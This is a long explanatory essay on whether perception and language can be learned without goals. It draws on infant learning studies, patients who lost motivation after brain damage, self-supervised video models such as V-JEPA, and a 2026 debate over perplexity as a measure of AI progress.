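The linguist Eric Lenneberg described an earlier, simpler case in *Understanding Language Without Ability to Speak* (1962). An eight-year-old boy had never been able to speak because of a disability he was born with, but he understood English and could follow quite complicated instructions. Lenneberg took this to show that children do not learn to understand speech by practising it. The boy could walk and play, but the children in Milan could do very little of either. Together, these cases make it unlikely that learning to understand a language depends on speaking or moving about.

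None of these children was purely passive. Fifteen of the 22 in Milan drove powered wheelchairs, using a tiny joystick or a switch that needed only a slight touch, so they resembled Walk's kittens in the go-cart. Nearly all went to school. They could look at what interested them, and they could use their eyes to refuse, insist and ask for things. A child who can signal "yes" with their eyes can get a great deal done through an attentive parent.

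### Two minutes of nonsense

Lenneberg's boy had eight years to learn English and good reason to want to. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport invented a tiny language to test how much infants pick up just by hearing it. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), they played infants two minutes of computer speech made of four nonsense words, such as "golatu" and "daropi", in random order. No pauses or stresses marked where one word ended and the next began.

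The only clue was how well one syllable predicted the next. For syllables A and B, this transitional probability is:

*P*(B after A) = number of times B follows A / number of times A occurs

The probability of the next syllable was 1 inside a word, since "la" always followed "go", and about one third at the end of a word, because any of the other three words might come next. Afterwards the infants heard whole words and sequences that straddled two words, such as "tudaro". They listened to the straddling sequences for longer, 7.6 seconds on average against 6.8, which suggests that these sounded less familiar. The infants had found the words within minutes, without reward or feedback.

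This is passive learning in the sense used here, because nothing the infants did affected which syllable came next. Younger infants can also learn this way from simpler material. Dutch infants aged two to three months listened for 12 minutes to vowels from a range between two English sounds. Afterwards, their brain responses to the two sounds differed if most of the vowels they had heard were near the ends of the range, but not if most were from the middle.

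Dividing a stream of sound into words is a small part of knowing a language. The infants could not learn a meaning for "golatu" because it had none, and four words spoken in an even voice are much easier to separate than the speech of a family talking over dinner.

### Mandarin from people and from screens

*Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested learning in conditions closer to real life. Infants start out able to hear differences between the sounds of all languages, but get worse at foreign ones between about 6 and 12 months. In the study, nine-month-old American infants had twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. Mandarin speakers read to one group and played with them. Other infants saw the same speakers and materials on a screen, or only heard the soundtrack, and a control group played with English speakers. All of them were then tested on telling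 apart two Mandarin consonants that English does not have.

| Group | Mandarin syllables heard, on average | Attention (1 to 5) | Result on the Mandarin sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | About 33,000 | 3.5 | 65.7% correct |
| Live English | None | 3.6 | 56.7% correct |
| Mandarin video | About 50,000 | 2.8 | No better than the English group |
| Mandarin sound only | About 50,000 | 1.5 | No better than the English group |

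Infants who had spent about five hours with Mandarin speakers did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. Infants given recordings instead learned nothing that the test could detect, even though the recordings contained more Mandarin than the live sessions. The groups were small (10 infants completed the live sessions and the test), but the result contrasts sharply with Saffran's experiment.

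Attention is part of the explanation, since infants paid less of it to the recordings. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because the infants who watched the video paid much more attention than those who only heard the sound, and learned no more. A live speaker also provides information that a recording can't. Infants tend to look where an adult is looking, so if she looks at a toy train as she names it, they have a better chance of picking out the word. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a person's presence both attracts attention and motivates learning.

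They draw a comparison with songbirds. Young zebra finches need contact with an adult tutor to learn its song, but they don't necessarily need to see it, since blindfolded birds learn if they can peck and groom. They can also learn from a recording if they press a key to play it. This suggests that an animal that does not learn from a loudspeaker may still learn when it helps cause the sound.

Kuhl and colleagues also take their findings as evidence that infants do not learn speech sounds in a module isolated from the rest of the mind. The findings do suggest that social interaction affects this learning, but a system that needs social interaction to develop could still run automatically in adults, as reading does.

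In a 2003 announcement by the University of Washington, Kuhl said that infants could learn the sounds "only if the language is produced by a human". Later results suggest that this claim was too strong. In an experiment that Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl reported in 2018, nine-month-olds touched a screen to start short clips of a Mandarin speaker, either alone or with another infant. Brain recordings showed that the infants with a companion learned better, although the companion knew no more Mandarin than they did. In UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018), Kuhl explains that a companion makes an infant more alert and so provides "motivation for learning".

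Infants learned more from the clips when they watched with a companion. This is perhaps the most useful result in the series, because the companion added no information about Mandarin, so the benefit is hard to explain if a live speaker helps only by pointing things out. The result also fits poorly with a purely passive account of learning, since the infants chose when to start each clip. But infants who watched alone could choose too, so control cannot explain the difference between the groups.

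Infants can sometimes learn from recordings without a companion, too. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites two studies in which infants regained abilities they had been losing. In one, infants of 8 to 10 months regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. In the other, 12-month-olds recovered their sensitivity to foreign rhythms by listening to a CD at home, where their parents had been told not to draw attention to the music.

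Words follow a similar pattern. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers watched an adult name an object. They were more likely to learn the word when the adult was talking to another adult than when she was talking to them, both in person and on video. So a child can learn from a conversation without taking part in it. The studies collected in *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development* found that children aged 3 to 11 regularly learn new words from videos. Company can still help at that stage. In *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers' Word Learning*, Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran (2026) found that a friendly group of classmates, played by cartoon characters on a tablet, helped preschoolers learn words.

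Learning a whole language is a different matter. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes a case in which deaf parents tried and failed to teach their hearing children English through television. Learning this way is hard whatever the child wants, because a child watching television in the 1970s had to work out English from conversations between strangers about things that were not in the room. A single family's failure does not show that it is impossible.

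### What interest does for a learner

Kuhl et al. (2008) conclude from findings like these that "learning requires more than computation". That seems right for human infants, but it leaves open whether the additional requirement affects what they learn or only whether they learn it. Chomsky distinguishes experience that shapes a grammar from experience that sets the learning going, and the same distinction applies here. The Mandarin speaker's company may have helped the infants learn, but the difference they learned was in the sounds she made, and would have been the same if she had been less engaging.

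If interest works mainly in this way, its role is enabling or contextual, to use researchers' terms for the role of movement. It would determine which sounds reach the learning process and how strongly. In a different kind of learner, something else might do the same job. A neural network's training program adjusts the weights on every example, regardless of any preference in the network, so the network cannot ignore an example the way an infant can ignore a recording.

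Interest may play a larger role in learning meaning. A toddler who wants a biscuit and says "biscuit" finds out at once whether the word works, and also learns something about asking. None of the experiments on syllables and consonants tests that kind of learning. The children in Milan, who understood whole sentences, had presumably learned this way for years, with their parents interpreting their gaze.

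### The learner still wants things

Every experiment here used a learner with wants, and nearly all relied on those wants to test what it had learned. Kuhl's infants turned their heads when they heard the consonant change because a toy bear would then bang a drum. Saffran's infants listened longer to what was unfamiliar because infants like novelty. The mice that had to steer down a corridor were thirsty. An infant with no interest in the bear would have failed Kuhl's test even if it could hear the difference, so this kind of test cannot detect learning in a creature that wants nothing.

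Brain recordings avoid this problem during testing but not during learning. Researchers took away walking, speech or control over the scene, but left the subjects' motivational systems intact. The passive kittens, the mice without control and the infants alone with a screen all still had hunger, curiosity and a liking for company throughout. Researchers could hardly have removed these motivations from birth, because a newborn animal that does not want milk will die before it can be tested.

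So these studies cannot settle whether perception and language are developmentally separable from goals, but they do weaken some reasons for denying it. If learning depended on goals because a learner has to walk, speak or steer to get the right data, the kittens with the toy cars, Lenneberg's boy and Saffran's infants should all have failed to learn. Anyone who still thinks learning depends on goals has to explain what wanting contributes besides attention and better data. A model trained on video from a camera on a child's head, for example, tests that more directly than the kittens do, because it gets its data without wanting any of it.

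## Patients who lose motivation and keep perception and language

Brain damage sometimes takes away most of an adult's wants. Some people with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, stop doing anything of their own accord. They stay where someone puts them and, if asked what is on their mind, say it is empty. Yet they often answer questions correctly and do tasks when asked. Neurologists call this condition auto-activation deficit, loss of psychic self-activation, or athymhormia. It is roughly the reverse of global aphasia, in which people lose language but keep their goals. Since researchers cannot raise an infant without wants, this condition is the nearest thing to a test of operational separability, which is whether perception and language keep working once goals are gone.

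The French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described the condition in the early 1980s. Their first case followed a wasp sting, and another followed carbon monoxide poisoning. In 1984 they reported on three patients who had normal intellectual capacities but were inert until another person stimulated them. In 1989 Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported the same combination of lost drive and preserved intellect in eight patients.

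### Silent until asked

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes in both caudate nuclei, which are part of the basal ganglia, he would sit in front of his neurologist without moving or speaking until he was asked the first question. He then answered briefly but appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He stayed like this for more than seven years and never seemed bored or sad.

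The professor's memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test. The examiner has a rule in mind, such as sorting by colour, and tells the person only whether each card is in the right place. After 50 cards he had not found the first rule. He could deal with a definite question, but not with a task that required him to make guesses and test them.

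Habib also describes a 19-year-old woman in Corsica whose parents once left her lying under a parasol on the beach. When they came back hours later, she was badly sunburnt because she hadn't moved to stay in the shade. We can't tell from the case whether she felt the heat and did nothing about it or hardly noticed it. This is generally hard to tell with these patients, because they seldom mention what they perceive unless someone asks.

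### LD's test scores

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes three years of follow-up with a patient known as LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he came out of a 15-day coma, he did not talk or start any activity without prompting. The researchers first tested him after four months, but he showed so little initiative that they completed only part of the session. They completed much more of the testing at 15 and 36 months.

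| Test | Typical score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (completing visual patterns) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Naming words in a category | 23 | 8 | 15 |
| Naming words that begin with a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Wisconsin test, rules found | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Between the last two sessions, LD's scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He began choosing films to watch and going shopping. Riveros and colleagues emphasise that his executive deficits, such as trouble planning and switching between rules, mostly remained.

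LD's Raven score is the most useful evidence on separability. Fifteen months after the injury, when he had little drive, he solved visual puzzles about as well as the average person, and he did no better once much of his drive had returned. His verbal score of 79 is harder to interpret. Only about 8% of people score lower, but he left school after eight years, so the injury may not explain all of the shortfall.

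LD's word fluency improved more clearly than his Raven or verbal scores. In a fluency test, the person gets a single instruction, such as to name as many animals as possible, and then has to keep finding words without further help. One would expect some improvement if LD's knowledge of words had stayed much the same while his initiative came back. Practice might also have produced the improvement, and Riveros and colleagues regard the change as slight.

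Drive can recover without much change in intellect, as in the previous case, and the reverse can also happen. Habib describes a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. His problems with memory and reasoning gradually disappeared over the next year, but his drive did not return. He stayed in bed every morning until someone encouraged him to get up.

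### The loops that get a person going

The basal ganglia form part of several parallel loops. Each starts in the frontal cortex, passes through the striatum (which includes the caudate), the globus pallidus and the thalamus, and returns to the frontal cortex. Some loops deal mainly with movement or planning. The limbic loop starts in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and also receives signals from the amygdala about what is rewarding or threatening.

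Habib compares the movement, planning and limbic loops to three gears, with the limbic gear driving the other two. If the limbic gear stops, the others are undamaged but stay still until something outside turns them. On this account, damage anywhere in the limbic loop should produce the same condition if it breaks the loop on both sides of the brain. One of Habib's patients had a stroke in the right caudate but lost motivation only after a second stroke several years later, in the white matter of the left frontal lobe.

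The location of the damage doesn't reliably predict whether a patient will lose motivation, though. Arnts, van Erp and colleagues (2020), in *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism*, cite patients who kept their motivation despite extensive damage to the anterior cingulate or the caudate. It is better established that damage to the basal ganglia seldom takes away language. Bhatia and Marsden (1994), in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia in man*, found that 28% of people with caudate lesions had abulia, a loss of will and initiative, while aphasia was extremely rare in people whose lesions were confined to the basal ganglia.

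### Three kinds of apathy

A patient who does nothing may have lost the desire to act, the ability to plan or the ability to start. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (Levy and Dubois, 2006) defines apathy as a reduction in voluntary, goal-directed behaviour and divides it into three kinds. In emotional-affective apathy, feelings no longer guide behaviour, so a man might know that his daughter is visiting but not bother to get dressed. This may follow damage to the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes or to the limbic parts of the basal ganglia. In cognitive apathy, the person can't work out the steps, so someone might want to cook dinner but be unable to organise it. This may follow damage to the outer surface of the frontal lobes or to the parts of the basal ganglia connected to it.

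Auto-activation deficit is the third and most severe kind. Levy and Dubois suggest that the basal ganglia normally amplify the most relevant signal at a given moment so that it stands out in the frontal cortex. Without this amplification, patients start no thoughts or actions on their own, although a strong outside prompt can still produce them.

If that is right, some patients might still have wants too weak to act on. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with a related problem, adynamia, who often talk about their plans and know what they want to do but do not start. These people would be poor evidence about perception without goals, because they have goals. Other patients seem to have lost more. Habib describes a retired police officer who never asked for food, even after a day without eating, and who ate dishes he had always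 disliked with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites.

Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, measured loss of motivation in KD, a 41-year-old man who had had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides. His IQ was normal, but after he lost his job he lacked the drive to claim unemployment benefit. In one test, he had to look as quickly as possible at a target that appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid money. Healthy people took an average of 206 milliseconds to look at the paying side and 219 to look at the other, while KD took almost the same time for both (235 and 236 milliseconds).

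The money made no measurable difference to KD's times, but they were within the normal range, so he saw the targets and moved his eyes to them nearly as fast as other people. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, he took 211 milliseconds on the side that earned money and 238 on the other. The drug presumably restored a sensitivity to reward that the strokes had suppressed but not destroyed. Later, on a different dopamine drug, he became more talkative and found a job. The experiment is good evidence that detecting a target does not depend on responding to its value. But KD was less severely affected than the professor, and he was trying to follow the instructions.

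### Dreams of shaving

Nobody prompts a sleeping person, so the dreams of patients who lack drive might show what the brain does with neither prompting nor motivation. Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013), in *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, compared 13 patients who had auto-activation deficit with 13 healthy people. They woke each person ten minutes into a period of REM sleep, when most dreams occur, and asked about dreams. According to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013), 4 of the patients reported a dream, compared with 12 of the healthy people. The patients' dreams were simple and unemotional. One man dreamt of shaving, which he never did unprompted when awake, and another dreamt of writing.

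The researchers proposed that the brainstem activates the sensory areas of the cortex during REM sleep, and that this is enough to produce simple images. If so, the brain can produce images of the world without the person starting any thought. Still, nine of the thirteen patients reported no dream, and LD said that his dreams had returned by the time he had regained much of his drive. Dreaming may therefore depend partly on the circuits that these patients had lost. Dreaming also differs from perception because the objects in a dream are not present.

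### Akinetic mutism

In akinetic mutism, patients are awake but hardly move or speak, even when prompted. They may seem indifferent to pain, thirst and hunger. Arnts and colleagues place this condition at the far end of the same range of disorders, and describe consciousness, attention and language as intact. But they note that cognitive tests are often of limited value because the patients can't speak or move. Part of the evidence that these abilities are intact is the "telephone effect", in which something unexpected, such as a ringing phone, suddenly gets a patient talking and moving. The effect ends soon after the stimulus stops.

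Patients' accounts after recovery give less support to the idea that everything else was intact. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes Mrs. T, who lay in bed silent and almost motionless after a stroke damaged both frontal lobes. With much coaxing she might say her own name or her children's. Months later, when she could answer questions, she said that being unable to communicate had not distressed her, and recalled, "I really had nothing to say." Her recollection is mainly evidence about her thoughts, but Damasio's impression at the time was that she had not specifically attended to what people showed her. If so, losing her drive may have reduced what she perceived as well as what she did.

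A brain scan can sometimes detect responses that a bedside examination misses. *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism?* (Comanducci, Casarotto and colleagues, 2023) describes a 65-year-old woman whose doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state after a burst aneurysm. During a period when she responded to no one, the researchers scanned her brain while telling her to open and close her right hand. Her hand did not move, but activity rose in the left premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements of the right hand, and in a part of the left temporal lobe involved in hearing. Weeks later, while taking a drug that increases dopamine activity, she began to move that hand when asked.

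The patient had probably understood the instruction. But the researchers compared her brain activity during the instruction with her activity at rest, so some of the response might have come from hearing words about a hand. If she was trying to move, she had taken on a goal that someone else had given her. Damage to the pathways from her brain to her limbs may also have hidden some of her attempts.

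### Answering as a borrowed goal

The cases of the professor and LD are good evidence that much of perception and linguistic competence can remain after spontaneous motivation is lost. They are weaker evidence that either can remain without any goals, because a patient who answers a question may briefly have the goal of answering it. The salesman stopped whatever he was doing as soon as people stopped encouraging him, which would be expected if they had been supplying his goals.

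LD's scores on the Stroop task at 15 months are slight evidence that language can be separated from goals. He named 44 patches of colour in the time allowed, but only 16 when the ink spelled the name of a different colour. Healthy people also slow down, from about 80 to 45. LD was evidently reading the words, even though he was supposed to ignore them and reading them made him worse at the task. His reading didn't serve the goal the examiner had given him, though without that goal he might not have looked at the page.

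These patients had not lost every goal of their own. The professor said that he did things "just because I ought to", and a sense of duty is still a motive. One of Laplane's patients felt compelled to count until reaching a multiple of nine, and LD had a milder habit of counting and checking. Someone who holds that perception requires present goals can therefore say that these patients still had enough of them. The cases also don't count against the milder view that past goals are enough, because all these people learned to see and speak while their motivation was normal.

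Many patients who lose motivation also have other deficits. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome Following Bilateral Thalamic and Right Putaminal Stroke* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who lacked initiative but also had executive problems and produced false memories. When such a patient gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the loss of drive contributed.

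Silence can have causes other than lost motivation. Levy, Greicius and colleagues (2025), in *Role for Left Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Generated, but not Externally Cued*, studied 307 people who had had surgery on the left side of the brain. One of them, the linguist Edwin Ko, could name objects, repeat sentences and describe simple pictures two days after his operation. But when his doctor asked what a linguist does, he struggled to find the words, although he loved the subject and wanted to explain it. Damage to an area on the inner surface of the left frontal lobe made this problem much more likely. This finding suggests that speaking without a cue depends on a brain process separate from both knowing the language and wanting to talk. Poor word fluency like LD's is therefore not a pure measure of motivation.

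Like the describer, and like a language model that produces text only when prompted, the professor answers questions sensibly, and nothing seems to happen in between. But he had wanted things for 60 years. Because he remembered having enthusiasm, he could tell his neurologist that he had lost it, whereas the describer could have learned the word only from other people's captions. A request also has to motivate a patient to respond, and Habib notes that in some cases even prompting fails to produce appropriate behaviour. The describer's program calculates an answer whenever a question arrives, with no need for motivation.

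## What AI systems learn from data without acting

A neural network trained only to predict has no history of pursuing goals, so it provides a more direct test of whether perception and language can develop without goals than the patients do.

A fair test of what prediction alone can teach uses base language models, which are trained only to predict text, or vision networks trained only to predict the missing parts of pictures or videos. The most capable AI systems are unsuitable because developers have also trained them by reinforcement, so their ability to prove theorems or repair programs can't be credited to prediction alone.

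### Learning from video

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match what the camera showed with what people were saying to the child. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The child's interest in objects such as balls probably affected where the camera pointed, although the network itself had no such interest.

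V-JEPA, a family of networks from Meta, learns from video without any words. The training program hides part of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a set of numbers called a representation, and a second network uses this to predict the representation of the hidden part. Training reduces the distance between the predicted representation and the real one. Because the networks don't have to predict every pixel, the representations can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. The networks could also reduce the distance to zero without learning anything about the videos, if the encoder gave every video the same representation. To discourage this, the program computes the target representations with a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

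In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA with a method that psychologists use on infants. They showed it pairs of videos that were the same except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. V-JEPA passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on one set of videos, 66% on a second and 62% on a third.

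The averages hide large differences between kinds of events. The table compares untrained networks with a smaller V-JEPA trained only on instructional videos, such as cooking demonstrations.

| What the impossible video violated | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Objects still exist when hidden | 51% | 86% |
| Objects keep their shape | 52% | 84% |
| Unsupported objects fall | 58% | 98% |
| Moving objects keep moving in the same way | 54% | 62% |
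| Solid objects do not pass through each other | No significant gain | No significant gain |

Gibson thought that an animal could tell a hidden bush from a destroyed one because it could walk back and see the hidden one again. V-JEPA learned something similar about hidden objects without controlling the camera. This counts against the view that such knowledge can come only from moving around. An enactivist can still deny that the network sees anything, but not on the grounds that it failed to learn the regularity.

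V-JEPA needed surprisingly little variety in its training video. A version trained on 128 hours of unique video, less than a week's worth, still scored above 70% on each property in the first set. However, training always used the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so that network went through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times, unlike any infant. Garrido and colleagues also chose, for each property, the length of preceding video that gave the best score. This inflates the scores somewhat, although they did the same for the untrained networks.

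The choice of training videos mattered more than the amount. The network learned almost nothing about physics from short clips of people moving objects, and it learned the most from instructional videos. A person filming a cooking demonstration keeps the pan in view and shows each step in order. People's goals therefore partly shape the videos, as they do the text that language models learn from.

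### Adding a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a larger version on more than a million hours of internet video, without any record of actions or rewards. To test what it had learned, they froze its weights and trained a small network to predict answers from its representations. The combined system correctly named 77.3% of the actions in a test that depends mainly on movement, such as telling whether someone is covering or uncovering an object. In kitchen videos, its five best guesses about what the cook would do next scored 39.7% on a standard measure, 44% better than the best earlier system. When connected to a language model, V-JEPA 2 scored 84.0% on a set of questions about videos, but this is a less direct test of what the video model learned because the language model had been trained separately on other data.

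Assran and colleagues then adapted the system to control a robot arm. They left the video encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how a movement of the arm would change the scene. A person sets the task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The program searches for movements whose predicted result is closest to that picture, makes the first movement, takes a new camera image and repeats the search. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, though the training data came from neither laboratory and included no rewards.

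This is unusually clear evidence for separability, because the researchers added the goal last and didn't have to change the perceptual part. The goal is a picture, which plays the same role as the target temperature in the greenhouse computer. The encoder would represent the scene the same way without the picture and the search. But it could not have controlled the arm on its own, because it had learned nothing from a million hours of video about what particular motor commands do. The mice in the virtual corridor also had to practise to learn how their running changed the view.

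### Failures of video models

Garrido and colleagues consider whether V-JEPA fails with solid objects and collisions because a learner has to act on objects to learn how they behave. Pezzulo and colleagues would presumably favour that explanation. Garrido and colleagues also suggest two simpler ones: collisions may be rare in the training videos, and the network could process only three or four seconds at a time.

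*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) examines another failure, in models that learn by predicting the next single frame. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is going up or down, so the model's target contains no information about speed, however good its encoder is. Representing position and motion separately fixed this and also improved planning. The fix did not require giving the model goals or letting it act.

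Models fall further behind people on harder tests. IntPhys 2, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, uses more complicated and realistic scenes. When it appeared, most models performed at chance on it, while people were nearly always right. Garrido and colleagues had suggested training on what infants see, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes a V-JEPA model trained on head-camera recordings from three young children. That model did no better on IntPhys 2. But the recordings amounted to about a ten-thousandth of the video used for the largest models, so the result doesn't show whether the network needed more video, a better design or something other than video.

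Developers have so far kept improving the passive stage. *LeVJEPA* (2026), for example, is an attempt to make video pre-training work without ad hoc safeguards like the slowly changing copy. Nobody has yet got an adult's grasp of physics out of video alone, but these failures don't show that goals are what is missing.

### What base models can do

GPT-3 is a good example of a base model because OpenAI trained it in 2020, before chatbots had written much of the text on the web. Tom Brown and colleagues report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that it could translate, answer questions about a passage and pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. When told that the made-up verb "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, it wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing farduddles. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and got about 80% of three-digit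 sums right, but it got most five-digit sums wrong.

Researchers can test a base model's grammar without asking it to do anything, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". On a collection of 67,000 such pairs, GPT-2, a base model from 2019, gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time, while people chose the grammatical sentence about 89% of the time. Unlike the tests of LD and of Kuhl's infants, this one doesn't depend on motivation, because researchers can read a base model's probabilities whether or not anything in it is trying to answer.

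GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion words and pieces of words, thousands of times more language than a child hears, but learning grammar may take much less. In the BabyLM Challenge of 2023, teams trained models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. The best entries did better on the organisers' language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. This weakens the argument that a learner without wants needs an enormous amount of text to compensate, though it doesn't show that children learn language the way these models do.

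OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for one model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. At that stage, reinforcement had made the model more helpful and better behaved but had hardly changed its knowledge. When the base model gave an answer a probability of 80%, that answer was right about 80% of the time, and post-training made this match noticeably worse.

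Newer base models are a less clean test because their training text includes a good deal of writing by models trained with reinforcement learning, and developers often add worked solutions that such models produced. A recent base model may therefore have learned from the successes of those models without ever receiving a reward itself.

### Does reinforcement add abilities?

Reinforcement learning has since become much more effective. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

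Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let each model attempt a problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If the probability of success on one attempt is *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models overtook them with more attempts. They think reinforcement makes a model favour methods that have earned rewards, so it finds those methods sooner but stops trying others that would occasionally have worked.

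A model given enough attempts can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On that stricter measure, the models trained by reinforcement stayed ahead even with many attempts.

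Other replies suggest that Yue's models had too little training, or training of the wrong kind. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The model learned to solve some logic puzzles that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model several ways of altering a string of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in succession. The model then learned to combine more than two. It did not learn this when it was rewarded only for applying them one at a time, or when it was given supervised training on correct examples of combinations.

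Both views are probably right about different cases. Short reinforcement training on familiar mathematics seems mostly to bring out skills the model already has, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can teach it to combine skills in new ways. The dispute matters less for perception and language than for reasoning, because in all of these experiments the base model could already read the problem before the reinforcement training.

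### The exchange over perplexity

In late 2026, two leading AI companies disagreed publicly about how much of a model's ability comes from prediction. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is based on the pre-training penalty, which Greene (2026) expresses in *Compression and Intelligence* as the number of bits needed to store each word. A word takes 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2 bits if one quarter and 3 bits if one eighth. Those three words average 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

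Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training a predictor on a very large amount of data produces the intelligence that AI developers' many other techniques are "mostly harnessing". He published perplexity figures for OpenAI's base models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that these figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since.

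The slow early period fits poorly with Pachocki's argument. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 predicted hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time must therefore have come after pre-training. Perplexity has fallen faster since then, which suggests that prediction has started to contribute more again, although the sample of code was small and the measurements may not be fully comparable across models.

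Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but objects that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures behind the objection, including scores on a scale that combines many capability tests.

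| OpenAI model | How well its base model predicts | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 much more pre-training than GPT-4o, but it was only 10 points ahead. These comparisons probably understate the effect of post-training, because GPT-4o had already had some. Kaplan also argues that a company could make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. A limit on perplexity, he argues, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

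In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress perplexity misses, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models predicted equally well, newer ones outscored older ones. Their scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this figure is roughly right, about half of the recent progress in open models has come from something other than better prediction, mainly post-training. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over directly to the leading companies' models.

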